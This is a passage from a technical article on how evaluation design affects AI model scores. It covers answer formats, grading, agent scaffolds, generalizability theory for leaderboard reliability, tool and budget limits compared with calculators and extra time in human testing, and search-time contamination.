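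Removing the answer options lowers some models' scores more than others. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) tested six models on 150 news questions, first with five options and then with none. Scores fell by about 11 points for Gemini 3 Pro and about 22 for GPT-4o mini. The main patterns between models stayed the same, although with only 150 questions each figure is uncertain by several points. Chandak and colleagues, however, found that several models changed rank. Both results are plausible because models with close scores change places most easily.

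Evaluators also can't convert every multiple-choice question to free response. "Which of these statements is true?" can't be answered without the statements. Chandak and colleagues kept only questions specific enough to have a single correct answer. An evaluator who drops questions should recalculate the multiple-choice score on the remaining ones before comparing it with the free-response score. Otherwise, the difference will reflect both the new format and the different set of questions.

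The effect of the answer format can also depend on whether a model receives text or speech. *Closing the Gap Between Text and Speech Understanding in LLMs* (2025) reports that smaller models, and some existing speech models, scored close to chance when the prompt contained the options. The researchers switched to the cloze format, which scores each answer by its probability. If those scores were compared with a text model's choice of letters, the two sets of results would differ in both modality and answer format.

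### Extracting and grading answers

A program or model must find and mark the answer in a free response, which adds another source of construct-irrelevant variance. Extraction can fail more often in one format than in the other. Sun and colleagues found that formatting mistakes, where the answer was right but the marking program could not accept it, made up 5.9% of errors with text and 8.0% with images.

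Language models grade more reliably when they are given the correct answer. On Chandak and colleagues' mathematics problems, the large model DeepSeek V3 had an agreement score of 0.72 with the checking program when it judged answers without the correct one. A model with only 1.7 billion parameters scored 0.97 when it judged whether answers matched the correct one.

A grader's reliability also varies by subject. Lin and colleagues used GPT-4o to grade their voice and text systems and compared 1,000 of its decisions with human ones. GPT-4o matched the human graders on 97.8% of answers overall and on every mathematics answer, but on only 84.3% of science answers. For speech, it graded a transcript, which can introduce errors. If a grader wrongly rejects 5% of correct spoken answers but no correct written ones, a model that answers 80% of questions correctly in both formats will appear to do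 4 percentage points worse in speech.

### Checks before comparing a text-only model with a multimodal one

Suppose a text-only model scores 80% on written questions, and a multimodal model scores 76% on the same questions as images. The text-only model seems to lead by 4 points. If the multimodal model scores 84% on the written version, it actually leads by 4 when both have the same input. The following checks can reveal this before anyone publishes a ranking:

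1. Decide whether the comparison is about the models or about the products built on them. For models, give both the text version. For products, test each one as its users have it.

2. Check that the text and the image contain the same information. Have someone who did not write the text version answer questions from it, and look for missing details as well as hints.

3. Remove the image and its description, and run both models again. Questions that they still answer correctly do not depend on the image and can hide the effect of the format.

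4. Run the multimodal model on the original text, on its own transcription and on the image. Then add blank images to the text to see whether the mere presence of an image changes its score.

5. Run every format with and without a request to reason step by step. Set the output limit high enough that few answers reach it, and record how long the answers are.

6. Render the images in at least two ordinary fonts and sizes. If the score moves by more than the difference between the models, the comparison depends on the typeface.

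7. Use the same answer format and grader for both models, and check a sample of the marking by hand in each format. For multiple choice, include the baselines in *A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* (2026). They are the score from chance, the score from always picking the option that was most often correct in training, and the score when each question appears with another question's options. A model that is really reading the questions should fall to chance on the last of these.

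Lau and colleagues show how to divide the loss measured in the fourth check into two parts:

text − image = (text − transcription) + (transcription − image)

For Qwen3-VL-8B, this gives 4.66 = −0.87 + 5.53. The first part is what the model loses by working from its own transcription. Here it is negative, so the model loses nothing. The second part, 5.53, is what it loses by working directly from the image. Clearer images may help if the first part is large. If the second is large, the evaluator can try asking for step-by-step reasoning or compare the models on text alone.

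Some questions can't be fairly converted to text. For example, someone describing a tangled diagram may have to solve the problem to describe it, which would give away the answer. The evaluator should drop such questions for both models and limit the claim to the questions that remain, because a text-only model can't be fairly tested on the others.

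## Changing the scaffold around a model

When an evaluator replaces a scaffold, the model stays the same but the program that controls its inputs and actions changes. Researchers disagree about how much this matters. Some report that a new scaffold moved a model's score by almost 30 percentage points, while others find that scores differ hardly more than they would between two runs of the old scaffold.

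### What a scaffold decides during a run

Before the first step, the scaffold gives the model standing instructions and a list of tools. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, measured this opening text in three coding scaffolds. It took up about 16,600 tokens in Claude Code, 7,000 in OpenCode and 800 in mini-SWE-agent, which offers the model only a command line. The scaffold then repeats these steps until the run ends:

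1. **Choose what the model sees.** The history of the run grows with every step. Claude Code and OpenCode shorten it automatically when it gets long. mini-SWE-agent doesn't, so a run ends if the history outgrows what the model can process.
2. **Ask for an action.** ReAct, a simple scaffold that METR uses, asks the model once and carries out its answer. In Triframe, another of METR's scaffolds, one copy of the model gives strategic advice, several copies propose actions and others rate the proposals. Only the action with the highest rating goes ahead.
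3. **Handle the reply.** If a reply is so long that it gets cut off, Claude Code prompts the model to continue and OpenCode does not.
4. **Carry out the action.** The scaffold runs the command and returns the result. It may also retry a failed request without involving the model.
5. **Decide whether to stop.** The run ends when the model submits an answer or reaches a limit on steps, time or tokens.

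A scaffold can do so much of the work that the score no longer depends on the model. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* gives an example from a benchmark in which an agent downloads trade records from an unreliable service, removes duplicates and submits the rest. The original scaffold retried failed downloads, removed the duplicates and submitted the records by itself. On one task, seven models from three providers submitted the same data and got full marks for accuracy. When the models had to do this work themselves, four still got full marks, GPT-4o averaged 40% and two scored zero.

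The original scaffold did the work that the test was meant to measure, so its scores could not support a claim about the models. But the stripped-down version may have required an extra skill just to submit an answer, because a model had to write out every record again. One of the models that scored zero could download most of the records but then submitted an empty file. Before comparing scaffolds, an evaluator should therefore list the decisions each one leaves to the model and check which are part of the ability being tested.

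### Conflicting results

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) reports a controlled comparison in which one model's score differed by up to 28 points between scaffolds. GAIA is a set of questions for general assistants that can involve searching the web, reading files and running code. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) found differences of no more than 8 points on command-line tasks. METR found no significant gain when it replaced its own scaffolds with Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. In *EverydayBench* (2026), a test of everyday digital work such as looking things up and preparing documents, one model passed two and a half times as many tasks with its best scaffold as with its worst.

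| Comparison | Models | Scaffolds | Tasks | Largest difference within one model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA (Starace) | 5 | 3 | 139, three attempts each | 28 points |
| tau-bench, customer service (*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*) | 3 | 4 | 15 | 27 points |
| Everyday digital work (*EverydayBench*) | 1 | 4 | 77 | 19 points |
| Hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified (Liu and Han) | 7 | 3 | 45 | 14 points |
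| Terminal-Bench Pro (Vats and Golev) | 2 | 3 | 50 | 8 points |
| Time horizon (METR) | 2 | 2 per model | METR's task set | Not significant |

These figures are not directly comparable. Each of the first five is the largest of several differences, and studies with more models and scaffolds are more likely to include a large one.

### How much of the difference is chance

A model's score also changes when the same test is rerun. In the tau-bench comparison, an identical rerun moved one score by 13 points, from 87% to 73%. The 27-point gap is between the best and worst of four scaffolds. On average, the gap between the highest and lowest of four noisy scores is about 1.8 times the gap between two. If 13 points is typical for a rerun, we would expect a gap of about 24 points between the best and worst of four identical scaffolds. One rerun gives only a rough idea of the noise, but the 27-point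 gap is weak evidence that the scaffolds differed at all.

Liu and Han compared the effects of changing the scaffold or the model with the variation between identical reruns. They ran seven models with Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, and reran every model with at least one of the three. They then counted how many of the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified switched between pass and fail from one run to another. The median was 13% of tasks whether they changed the scaffold or changed nothing, and 26% when they changed the model.

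Forty-five tasks are too few to rule out important scaffold effects. Liu and Han calculate that a test of this size would detect a 13-point difference only about half the time, while a test with 445 easier tasks would detect a 5-point difference four times in five. They used the larger set to compare each pair of scaffolds on four models, for 12 comparisons in total. In eight of them, the 90% confidence interval for the score difference lay entirely within 5 points of zero. By the equivalence test for bridge studies, the two scaffolds in those eight cases are interchangeable for any decision where a 5-point difference doesn't matter.

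A difference between scaffolds can be statistically significant in one run but not when another run is added. With the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, all three scaffolds scored within 0.2 points of one another on the first run of the larger set. On the second run, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, a significant gap after correction for multiple tests. Over both runs, the gap was 1.8 points and not significant.

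The small differences in the other two studies do not establish equivalence either. The 95% interval for Vats and Golev's 8-point gap runs from 0 to 18 points. METR repeatedly resampled its results and recalculated the time horizons for each sample. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of these samples for Opus 4.5, so neither scaffold had a visible advantage. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5% of the samples for GPT-5, so Triframe was probably a little better, if anything. These percentages do not show how large the true difference could be, and METR concludes only that Claude Code and Codex don't make a huge difference for these two models.

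### What else changed with the scaffold

On the harder of two GAIA levels, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% with ReAct and 84% with a scaffold that divides the work between a planner, an actor and a rater. Chance is unlikely to explain this 28-point difference. A third scaffold, in which the model writes a plan and then carries it out, also did much better than ReAct.

However, Starace's ReAct scaffold also had different tools. It used a web browser that the model had to operate, while the other two scaffolds had a search tool and a text editor. In the statistical analysis for Opus 4.7, those two scaffolds led ReAct by similar margins (1.20 and 1.29 in log-odds), although they organise the work differently. Their advantage may therefore come from the tools and explicit planning they share. Running ReAct with the search tool and the text editor would show which of these matters.

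A software error also interrupted many of the Claude runs, mainly with the two planning scaffolds. The 28-point gap excludes those runs. Counting them as wrong reduces the gap to 14 points, which is probably too low because some would have succeeded. But 28 points may be too high. The error occurred when a model fetched web pages, so excluding the affected runs may have removed some of the harder questions.

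A poor connection between scaffold and benchmark can have an even larger effect. Liu and Han cite a study in which one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one. When METR tested Claude Code and Codex, it looked for tasks on which they did far worse than its own scaffolds and read the records of those runs. In some cases the scoring program had rejected correct answers because they contained extra spaces or line breaks, and METR rescored them. An evaluator should also check the old scaffold's surprising failures this way, because correcting errors for only one scaffold favours that scaffold.

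Scaffolds may also count tokens differently. Vats and Golev report that OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose, another open-source scaffold. With one of the two models, Goose's reported total averages only about 750 tokens per turn. That seems too low for a scaffold that resends the growing history to the model at each turn, so the total may leave out the repeated text. Vats and Golev mention differences in token accounting as one possible cause of the gap. Liu and Han calculated costs from the tokens in each run and found that the most expensive of their three scaffolds cost between 3% and 300% more than the cheapest, depending on the model and tasks.

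### Differences between models and tasks

Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffold. These are the gaps between each model's best and worst scaffold, leaving out the runs with the software error:

| Model | Easier level | Harder level |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 points | 26 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 points | 22 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 points | 28 points |
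| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 points | 17 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 points | 6 points |

The prediction held for the three Claude models on the easier questions but not on the harder ones. One explanation is that Opus 4.7 could solve the easier questions with any scaffold. The best of three scores is always at least as high as the worst, so the smallest gaps may be noise. But the larger gaps show that the effect of a scaffold depends on the model. The plan-then-act scaffold gave Gemini its best result on the harder questions, 86%, while Haiku scored only 23% with it on the easier questions.

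Liu and Han also found scaffold effects that changed direction from model to model. With Qwen3.8-27B on the larger set of tasks, OpenCode was 8 to 9 points behind the other two scaffolds, probably because of how it handled long replies. In 34 runs, OpenCode stopped after a reply was cut off, and 33 of those runs failed. Allowing longer replies on the affected tasks raised successes from 86 to 99 out of 146, although this gain was not quite statistically significant. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode was 14 points ahead of mini-SWE-agent on the hardest tasks and about even with it on the easier ones.

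Scaffolds seem to matter most when they help a model avoid a limit it would otherwise hit. In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) limited a model to 20,480 tokens of context and compared two versions of one scaffold on 169 coding tasks. The first version kept the full history. The second shortened old tool results as space ran out and intervened when the model repeated itself or got stuck. The model solved 43 tasks with the first version and 72 with the second, which also helped three other models. Evaluators shouldn't expect a similar gain when the full history fits easily in the context.

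A model that reaches a limit might have failed the task anyway. With Qwen3.8-27B, mini-SWE-agent ran out of space on 11 of the 45 hardest tasks, but the other two scaffolds failed most of the same tasks without running out.

### Developers' training for their own scaffolds

A developer can train a model to work well with its own scaffold, which might give that scaffold an advantage no outside one can match. Liu and Han cite a study in which models trained on records from one scaffold lost up to 29 points when moved to another. Before that training, the models' scores varied far less between scaffolds.

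The HAL team suggested this explanation for the 36-point gain when Opus 4.5 moved from CORE-Agent to Claude Code on CORE-Bench. If training for Claude Code were the main cause, Opus 4.5 should also have gained on other tasks, but METR found that Claude Code had no advantage over ReAct with the same model. Much of the gain therefore probably came from something about CORE-Agent or CORE-Bench, such as CORE-Agent's detailed instructions or the benchmark's faulty tasks. When Nadgir and colleagues later ran Opus 4.5 on their corrected set of tasks, the gap between the two scaffolds was only 8 points (82% against 90%).

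Later evidence is mixed. In three runs with Claude Code, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36, 37 and 36 of Liu and Han's 45 hardest tasks. It solved 37 with mini-SWE-agent and 38 with OpenCode. In *EverydayBench*, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna passed 25 of 77 tasks with Codex, 17 with Goose, 16 with Pi and 10 with Qwen Code. This could be because OpenAI trained the model for Codex, or because Codex is a better scaffold for this kind of work.

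An evaluator can separate the two explanations by running models from two developers in both developers' scaffolds. If Codex is the better scaffold, both models should score higher in it. If training is responsible, each model should do relatively better in its own developer's scaffold.

The kind of work a scaffold was built for also matters. Developers build Claude Code and Codex mainly for people who check in on the agent as it works, but an evaluation usually runs without anyone watching. METR noticed that GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by offering further help to a user who wasn't there. METR also cautions that GPT-5-Codex, a related model, may be much better at using Codex than GPT-5 is.

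### Generalizability theory

Generalizability theory is a method for dividing the variation in scores by cause and estimating how reliable another test design would be. Lee Cronbach and colleagues set it out in a 1972 book on measuring behaviour. A school might use it to find out whether essay marks depend most on the student, the question or the examiner. Hardy and colleagues apply it to AI agents, with scaffolds taking the place of examiners.

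Their statistical model for a single benchmark is:

log-odds of success = average + task + model + scaffold + (task × model) + (task × scaffold) + (model × scaffold)

Each term after the average has a variance, which measures how much it differs from case to case:

| Variance | What it measures | Can it change the ranking of models? |
|---|---|---|
| *M* (model) | Differences between models, averaged over tasks and scaffolds | Yes: this is the signal |
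| *I* (task) | Some tasks are harder for every model | No |
| *A* (scaffold) | Some scaffolds help every model | No |
| *MA* (model × scaffold) | Some models suit some scaffolds | Yes, as error |
| *IM* (task × model) | Some models are better at some tasks | Yes, as error |
| *IA* (task × scaffold) | Some scaffolds help on some tasks | No |
| *e* (residual) | Chance and anything else specific to one run | Yes, as error |

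The "no" entries assume that every model takes the same tasks with the same scaffolds, so these effects cancel out. The residual is π²/3 (about 3.29), the standard value for pass-or-fail results on the log-odds scale.

If every model takes *t* tasks with each of *a* scaffolds, the reliability of the ranking of models is:

reliability = *M* / [*M* + *MA*/*a* + *IM*/*t* + *e*/(*a* × *t*)]

The result, which is between 0 and 1, is the squared correlation between the models' measured scores and the average scores they would get over all similar tasks and scaffolds. Adding tasks reduces the errors that involve tasks, but only adding scaffolds can reduce *MA*/*a*.

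Suppose *M* is 1.0, *MA* is 0.8, *IM* is 1.0 and *e* is 3.29. With one scaffold and 100 tasks:

reliability = 1.0 / (1.0 + 0.8/1 + 1.0/100 + 3.29/100) = 1.0 / 1.843 = 0.54

With four scaffolds and 25 tasks, each model still makes 100 runs:

reliability = 1.0 / (1.0 + 0.8/4 + 1.0/25 + 3.29/100) = 1.0 / 1.273 = 0.79

The correlation with the ideal scores rises from about 0.74 to 0.89 at no extra cost in runs. Other designs give these results:

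| Scaffolds | Tasks | Runs per model | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 0.54 |
| 1 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 0.56 |
| 2 | 50 | 100 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 25 | 100 | 0.79 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 0.82 |
| 50 | 2 | 100 | 0.65 |

With one scaffold, running more than 100 tasks barely reduces the error, because nearly all of it comes from relying on that scaffold. Two tasks are too few, however many scaffolds the evaluator uses. The formula also leaves out the work of connecting each scaffold to the benchmark and checking it, so three or four scaffolds may be best in practice.

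The answer changes if the evaluator wants to rank complete systems. The scaffold is then part of what is being compared, and its effects count as signal:

reliability = (*M* + *A* + *MA*) / [*M* + *A* + *MA* + (*IM* + *IA* + *e*)/*t*]

If *A* is 0.5 and *IA* is 1.0, the reliability with 100 tasks is 2.3 / (2.3 + 0.053), or 0.98. A leaderboard can therefore identify the best system very reliably while being only a mediocre guide to which model is best.

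Effects that cancel out in a ranking still matter for a pass mark because they move every score, so the evaluator has to add *A*, *I* and *IA* to the errors. When *I* is 6.0, this lowers the reliability of a model's score with one scaffold and 100 tasks from 0.54 to 0.41.

### How reliable agent leaderboards are

Hardy and colleagues estimated these variances for the nine benchmarks on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. The reliability of system rankings ranged from 0.935 to 0.994, and that of model rankings from 0.148 to 0.841. Here are five of the nine:

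| Benchmark | Ranking of systems | Ranking of models | Ranking of models with unlimited tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard | 0.972 | 0.841 | 0.892 |
| tau-bench Airline | 0.944 | 0.572 | 0.669 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 0.993 | 0.543 | 0.552 |
| GAIA | 0.990 | 0.318 | 0.325 |
| Online-Mind2Web (tasks on live websites) | 0.974 | 0.148 | 0.153 |

Adding tasks would have raised the reliability of model rankings by at most about 0.10 on any of the nine benchmarks. Spreading the tasks over several benchmarks helps more when the claim is about performance on many kinds of task. Hardy and colleagues project that dividing a fixed number of tasks among all nine benchmarks, instead of drawing them all from one, would raise the reliability of an overall model ranking from about 0.44 to 0.75.

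They also calculated how well two scaffolds agree on the ranking of models, much as schools check whether two examiners agree:

agreement = (*M* + *IM*/*t*) / (*M* + *IM*/*t* + *MA* + *e*/*t*)

In the worked example with 100 tasks, the agreement is 0.55. On the real benchmarks, it ranged from 0.151 on Online-Mind2Web to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard. These estimates are very uncertain because each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds. The 95% interval runs from 0.004 to 0.577 for Online-Mind2Web and from 0.631 to 0.947 for CORE-Bench Hard.

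CORE-Bench Hard has the highest agreement between scaffolds, even though moving to Claude Code sent Opus 4.1 from first place to last among four models. The agreement is measured across 34 models, whose scores span a wider range than on any of the other benchmarks. Rankings from two scaffolds can both place strong models above weak ones and still differ in the order of a few strong ones. The same benchmark would have lower reliability for a group of models with similar abilities.

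The choice of scaffolds may also help explain why model rankings look so fragile on the leaderboard, while in Liu and Han's study changing the scaffold seems to have about the same effect as a rerun. The leaderboard usually pairs a general scaffold with one built for the benchmark, and these may differ more than the three coding scaffolds that Liu and Han compared. An evaluator should therefore estimate variances from a trial with the models and scaffolds that the claim is about, rather than borrow them from another leaderboard.

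That trial should run every model with every scaffold on the same tasks, and repeat at least some of the runs. Hardy and colleagues had few repeated runs, so they could not tell whether differences in results came from chance or from a model suiting a particular scaffold on a particular task.

### Three scaffold policies

An evaluator can give every model the same scaffold, give each model the scaffold that suits it best, or average each model's scores over several scaffolds. The CORE-Bench results from before the grading corrections show how the choice can change a ranking:

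| Model | CORE-Agent for all | Claude Code for all | Best of the two | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% (3rd) | 78% (1st) | 78% (1st) | 60% (1st) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% (2nd) | 62% (2nd) | 62% (2nd) | 53% (2nd) |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% (1st) | 42% (4th) | 51% (3rd) | 47% (3rd) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% (4th) | 47% (3rd) | 47% (4th) | 40% (4th) |

**Using one common scaffold** for every model is cheap and easy to repeat, but it can be unfair because some models suit the scaffold better than others. The HAL team chose this approach because it assumed that models and scaffolds were only loosely connected. According to *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, the Opus 4.5 result led the team to consider looking for scaffolds that work well with specific models. A common scaffold still works well for tracking small changes between versions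 of one model, provided the evaluator states that the results apply to that scaffold.

**Using each model's best scaffold** is the right policy for finding out what a model can do with good support, which safety evaluators often need to know. METR comes close to this policy. It measured Opus 4.5 with ReAct and GPT-5 with Triframe, and its preliminary tests suggest that each model does better with that scaffold than with the other one.

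Reporting a model's highest score across several scaffolds usually overstates its performance because the scores are noisy. If four scaffolds are equally good and each score has a standard error of 3 points, the best of the four will be about 3 points above the model's true score on average. A model tested with more scaffolds also has an unfair advantage. The evaluator should try the same number of scaffolds for every model, choose between them using separate tasks, and then report the score from a new run on the main test.

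**An average over several scaffolds** gives the best support for a general claim that one model is better than another. It takes more work to set up, and the average may not describe any product that people use. It also depends on which scaffolds the evaluator includes. Four versions of the same simple loop would count as four scaffolds but provide little more information than one, while a scaffold with a faulty connection would lower the average for reasons unrelated to the model's ability. The evaluator should choose scaffolds that work in different ways, check each for faults, and publish the separate scores alongside the average.

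A customer who has already chosen a scaffold should test the candidate models in that scaffold instead of following any of these policies, because performance in other scaffolds doesn't matter to the decision.

Averaging also reduces the effect of later scaffold changes. Suppose an evaluator uses four scaffolds and has to replace one, and a typical model scores 8 points higher with the replacement. The average rises by only 2 points, and the three remaining scaffolds still provide a direct comparison with the old results. With a single common scaffold, the whole 8 points would appear in the trend, and the evaluator would need a bridge study to remove them.

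## Changing tools, time and computing budget

An evaluator can also keep the scaffold and change only the tools a model may use or how long it may work. Schools have faced both choices with calculators and time limits. They have found that a calculator helps students on some questions and hurts them on others, and that a time limit can affect scores even when the test isn't meant to measure speed.

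### Calculators

O'Riordan and Domaleski point out that on a test of computation, a calculator does the work being tested. On a test of mathematical reasoning, its effect depends on the question. *Research on Mathematics Test Accommodations Relevant to NAEP Testing* (Tindal and Ketterlin-Geller, 2004) describes a study of the PSAT, a preliminary version of the SAT, in which students with and without calculators differed by only 4 points on the SAT scale. Another study found up to 12 questions with differential item functioning (DIF), eight of which were harder when students could use calculators. A third found that calculators helped with computations and fractions, but not with reasoning questions that contained numbers and required little calculation. Students who used calculators more were also less likely to finish, even though the more capable students used them more.

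Test owners can therefore decide question by question whether to allow a tool. Tindal and Ketterlin-Geller suggest dividing a test into sections and allowing calculators only where computation is not the target skill. One policy in the Institute on Community Integration's *Accommodations Toolkit* makes an exception for students whose disability prevents them from doing even single-digit arithmetic, and lets them use a calculator throughout. They can then attempt the rest of each question, but their scores can't be used as evidence of how well they calculate.

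### Extra time

Bridgeman, Trapani and Curley (2003), in *Effect of Fewer Questions Per Section on SAT I Scores*, gave students more time per question by removing questions from a 30-minute section. Some students had 35 verbal questions, some 27 and some 23, which raised the time per question from 51 seconds to 67 or 78. The researchers compared the groups on the 23 questions common to all three versions. The section did not count towards students' scores, but they didn't know which section it was, so they had a reason to try.

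*Why Bother with Research When We Have Common Sense?* (Bridgeman, 2012) reports that the longest time limit raised scores by less than 10 points on a scale from 200 to 800. In mathematics, a similar change added about 20 points, or two more right answers out of 60. Students who scored 400 or lower gained nothing, and they did worse on two of the four mathematics sections. Bridgeman's explanation is that the hardest questions came last, so weaker students with extra time reached them and answered wrongly, which lowered their scores more than leaving them blank would have.

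The National Research Council reports that on many other tests, students without disabilities do gain from extra time. Sireci argues that the meaning of such a gain depends on whether speed is part of what the test is meant to measure. If it is, extra time probably inflates the scores. If not, the limit was too strict and everyone should get more time.

Test owners often set a time limit without deciding which case applies. Jurich (2020) writes in *A History of Test Speededness* that convenience and cost have mostly determined time limits. When students run short of time, their scores mix speed with knowledge, and questions near the end look harder than they are. Jurich considers one old rule for judging limits unreliable. It counted a limit as harmless if at least 80% of students reached the last question, but students who rush or guess also reach it. A better definition, from 1951, is based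 on how much students' relative scores would change with more time.

Sometimes speed is part of what a test is meant to measure. In the same book, Lovett describes a survey of 290 teachers at osteopathic medical schools. Over 93% agreed that recalling and applying knowledge without hesitation was a professional standard needed to protect the public. The examining board gives candidates no extra time to examine simulated patients, but it may give them more time to type up their findings.

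Researchers still disagree about whether extra time inflates scores. Lovett cites a study in which students who took the American law school entrance test with extra time scored about the same as others, but later earned first-year grades almost half a standard deviation lower. The education organisation Digital Promise analysed records of the 2017 NAEP mathematics test and concluded that 50% more time helped students with learning disabilities without inflating their scores. Neither study settles the question, because the law students with extra time also differed from the others in having disabilities, and the NAEP records can't show what the students given extra time would have scored without it.

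### Code interpreters

A code interpreter, which runs programs that the model writes, can do much more than a calculator. Its effect on a test of mathematical reasoning also varies by question:

| Question | What the interpreter can do | Effect on the test |
|---|---|---|
| What is the monthly payment on this loan? | The arithmetic, once the model has chosen the formula | Removes slips |
| In how many ways can eight people sit round a table if two of them refuse to sit together? | List all 5,040 arrangements and count the 3,600 that qualify | Replaces the reasoning |
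| Why are there infinitely many prime numbers? | Almost nothing | None |

NAEP sorts its mathematics questions in a similar way, as calculator-inactive, calculator-neutral or calculator-active. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, draw the general lesson that a tester has to find out what a tool can do on each question alone. They developed their method for people who take tests with an AI assistant, but it also suits models with tools. The chance of a right answer is:

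*P* = *c* + (1 − *c*) × *F*

Here *F* is the chance that the test taker solves the question by their own reasoning, and *c* is the floor, the chance that someone who can't do that reasoning succeeds by relying on the tool. An evaluator could estimate the floor for a code interpreter by running a simple program that tries every possibility, or a weak model with the same tool. Peh and colleagues advise basing the estimate on the strongest low-effort strategy and repeating it after any change to the tool or the question's wording.

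The floor also makes a question less informative about reasoning, leaving only 1 − *c*/*P* of its information. If the floor (*c*) is 60% and a model has a 50% chance of solving the question by reasoning, it will answer correctly 80% of the time (*P*), and only a quarter of the information remains. The evaluator would need about four times as many such questions to measure reasoning as precisely as before.

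### Scores with and without search

Gui (2026) argues in *When the Target Domain Changes* that an English test score earned without AI does not by itself show how well a student communicates with AI's help. Likewise, a model's score without search does not show how well it does research, so an evaluator making claims about both recall and research needs one score without search and another with it.

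Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, measured both for Tongyi Deep Research, an agent that searches the web over many steps. They used six sets of medical questions and also checked how often the agent opened a page that gave away the answer:

| Benchmark | Without search | With search | Questions whose answer the agent found online |
|---|---|---|---|
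| MedQA | 89.0% | 91.3% | 2.7% |
| MedMCQA | 72.5% | 87.3% | 24.3% |
| MMLU, medical subjects | 92.0% | 94.9% | 7.7% |
| MedXpertQA | 28.4% | 40.6% | 0.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, 149 questions | 15.4% | 24.8% | 2.0% |
| Medbullets | 73.2% | 76.2% | 3.0% |

Search can also change the gap between models' scores. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) reports results for several models on BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions meant to require long web searches. Without tools, MiniMax M2.5 answered 44.5% of the questions correctly at least once in four attempts, and DeepSeek V4 Pro answered 20.4%. With search, a page reader and a code interpreter, they reached 73.0% and 69.8%, which cut MiniMax's lead from 24 points to 3.

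MiniMax's high score without tools suggests that BrowseComp partly measures what a model already knows. To reduce this effect, *LiveBrowseComp* uses 335 questions that depend on obscure facts from the previous 90 days. Every model scored below 2% on them without tools. With tools, MiniMax came last of 11 models, and the older DeepSeek v3.2 rose from last place on BrowseComp to sixth. Differences in prior knowledge could explain these changes in rank, but the topics also changed, and 11 models are too few to separate the two causes.

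Adding a search tool can even lower scores. In another experiment, the researchers let six models search a collection of documents after removing everything that supported the right answers. On average, the models solved 6.2% of questions at least once in four attempts, compared with 26.1% without tools. Kimi-K2.6 fell from second place to last. The collection still contained misleading documents, so this test was harsher than an ordinary search that finds nothing. But it shows that a model's score with tools is not simply the sum of its knowledge and its search ability.

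### Answers that search finds online

A search agent may find the test's questions and answers on a data-sharing site, a forum or an exam-preparation page. Wang and colleagues call this search-time contamination. In MedQA runs, the agent's working answer was right 8% of the time just before the agent found the published answer and 90% of the time just after.

The table helps to separate copying from research. On MedXpertQA, search raised the score by about 12 points, but the agent found answers to fewer than 1% of the questions, so copying can explain less than one point of the gain. On MedMCQA, it found answers to almost a quarter of the questions. It got about 95% of those right and about 85% of the rest, so leaving out the questions it found answers to lowers its score by about 2 points. To measure how much search helped on the remaining questions, an evaluator would also have to recalculate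 the no-search score on those questions alone.

Wang and colleagues conclude that contamination inflated scores by up to 4%, with the largest effect on Humanity's Last Exam. This matches the gap between the agent's overall score of 24.8% and its 20.8% on questions whose search results contained no suspicious links. But the agent found the actual answers to only three of the 149 questions, which could have added at most 2 points. The rest of the gap may be due to the questions with suspicious links being easier. However, in a check on Medbullets, the detection method missed about one in six of the exposed answers that people found, so the true number may be somewhat higher than three.

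Finding many answers online does not necessarily raise a score much. Google's Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions, but its score rose only from 97% without search to 99% with it. Step Deep Research, another agent, found 9 answers and rose from 92% to 93%, so search did not change their ranking. Gemini had almost no room to improve, so these scores can't show how much it would gain from exposed answers on a harder test.

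Blocking a list of known websites prevents only some leaks. Restricting the agent to trusted sources can also fail. Valyu Deep Research, which seems to search curated sources such as medical papers, found no MedQA answers but exposed answers for 78% of questions in PubMedQA, a test built from medical papers. Wang and colleagues recommend giving every agent the same closed collection of documents, publishing full search records and restricting access to the questions. A closed collection also keeps search results from changing between an old and a new evaluation, although the scores are a weaker guide to performance on the live web.

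### Limits on tokens, steps and money

Limits on tokens, steps and money are the AI counterpart of a time limit. Each one favours different models. A token limit disadvantages models that reason at length, and the same limit allows different amounts of text because developers divide text into tokens differently. A step limit favours models that do a lot in each step. How much a model can do within a money limit depends on prices, which can change while the model stays the same.

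*LiveBrowseComp* allowed 250 steps and 256,000 tokens of context per question, and did not shorten the history when the context filled up. The paper accepts that this may have lowered scores but argues that comparisons remain fair because every model had the same scaffold. That holds only if the limits affect the models about equally, which would not be the case if one model ran out of context on 20% of the questions and another on 2%.

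An evaluator can start checking whether a limit affects results by counting the runs that reach it. A low count suggests the limit has little effect but doesn't prove it, because a model that is shown its remaining budget may rush. A stronger check is to run every model on a sample of tasks with the old limit and with double the limit. Retrying only the runs that hit the limit would be misleading, because some would succeed on a second attempt even without extra budget.

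A larger budget also can't help a model that submits its answer early. Sireci recounts the same objection to a study of extra reading time, that students who had already finished had no chance to improve. To find out what a model can do with more effort, an evaluator may have to tell it to keep checking its work, and should then give every model that instruction.

### Why one cutoff can reverse a ranking

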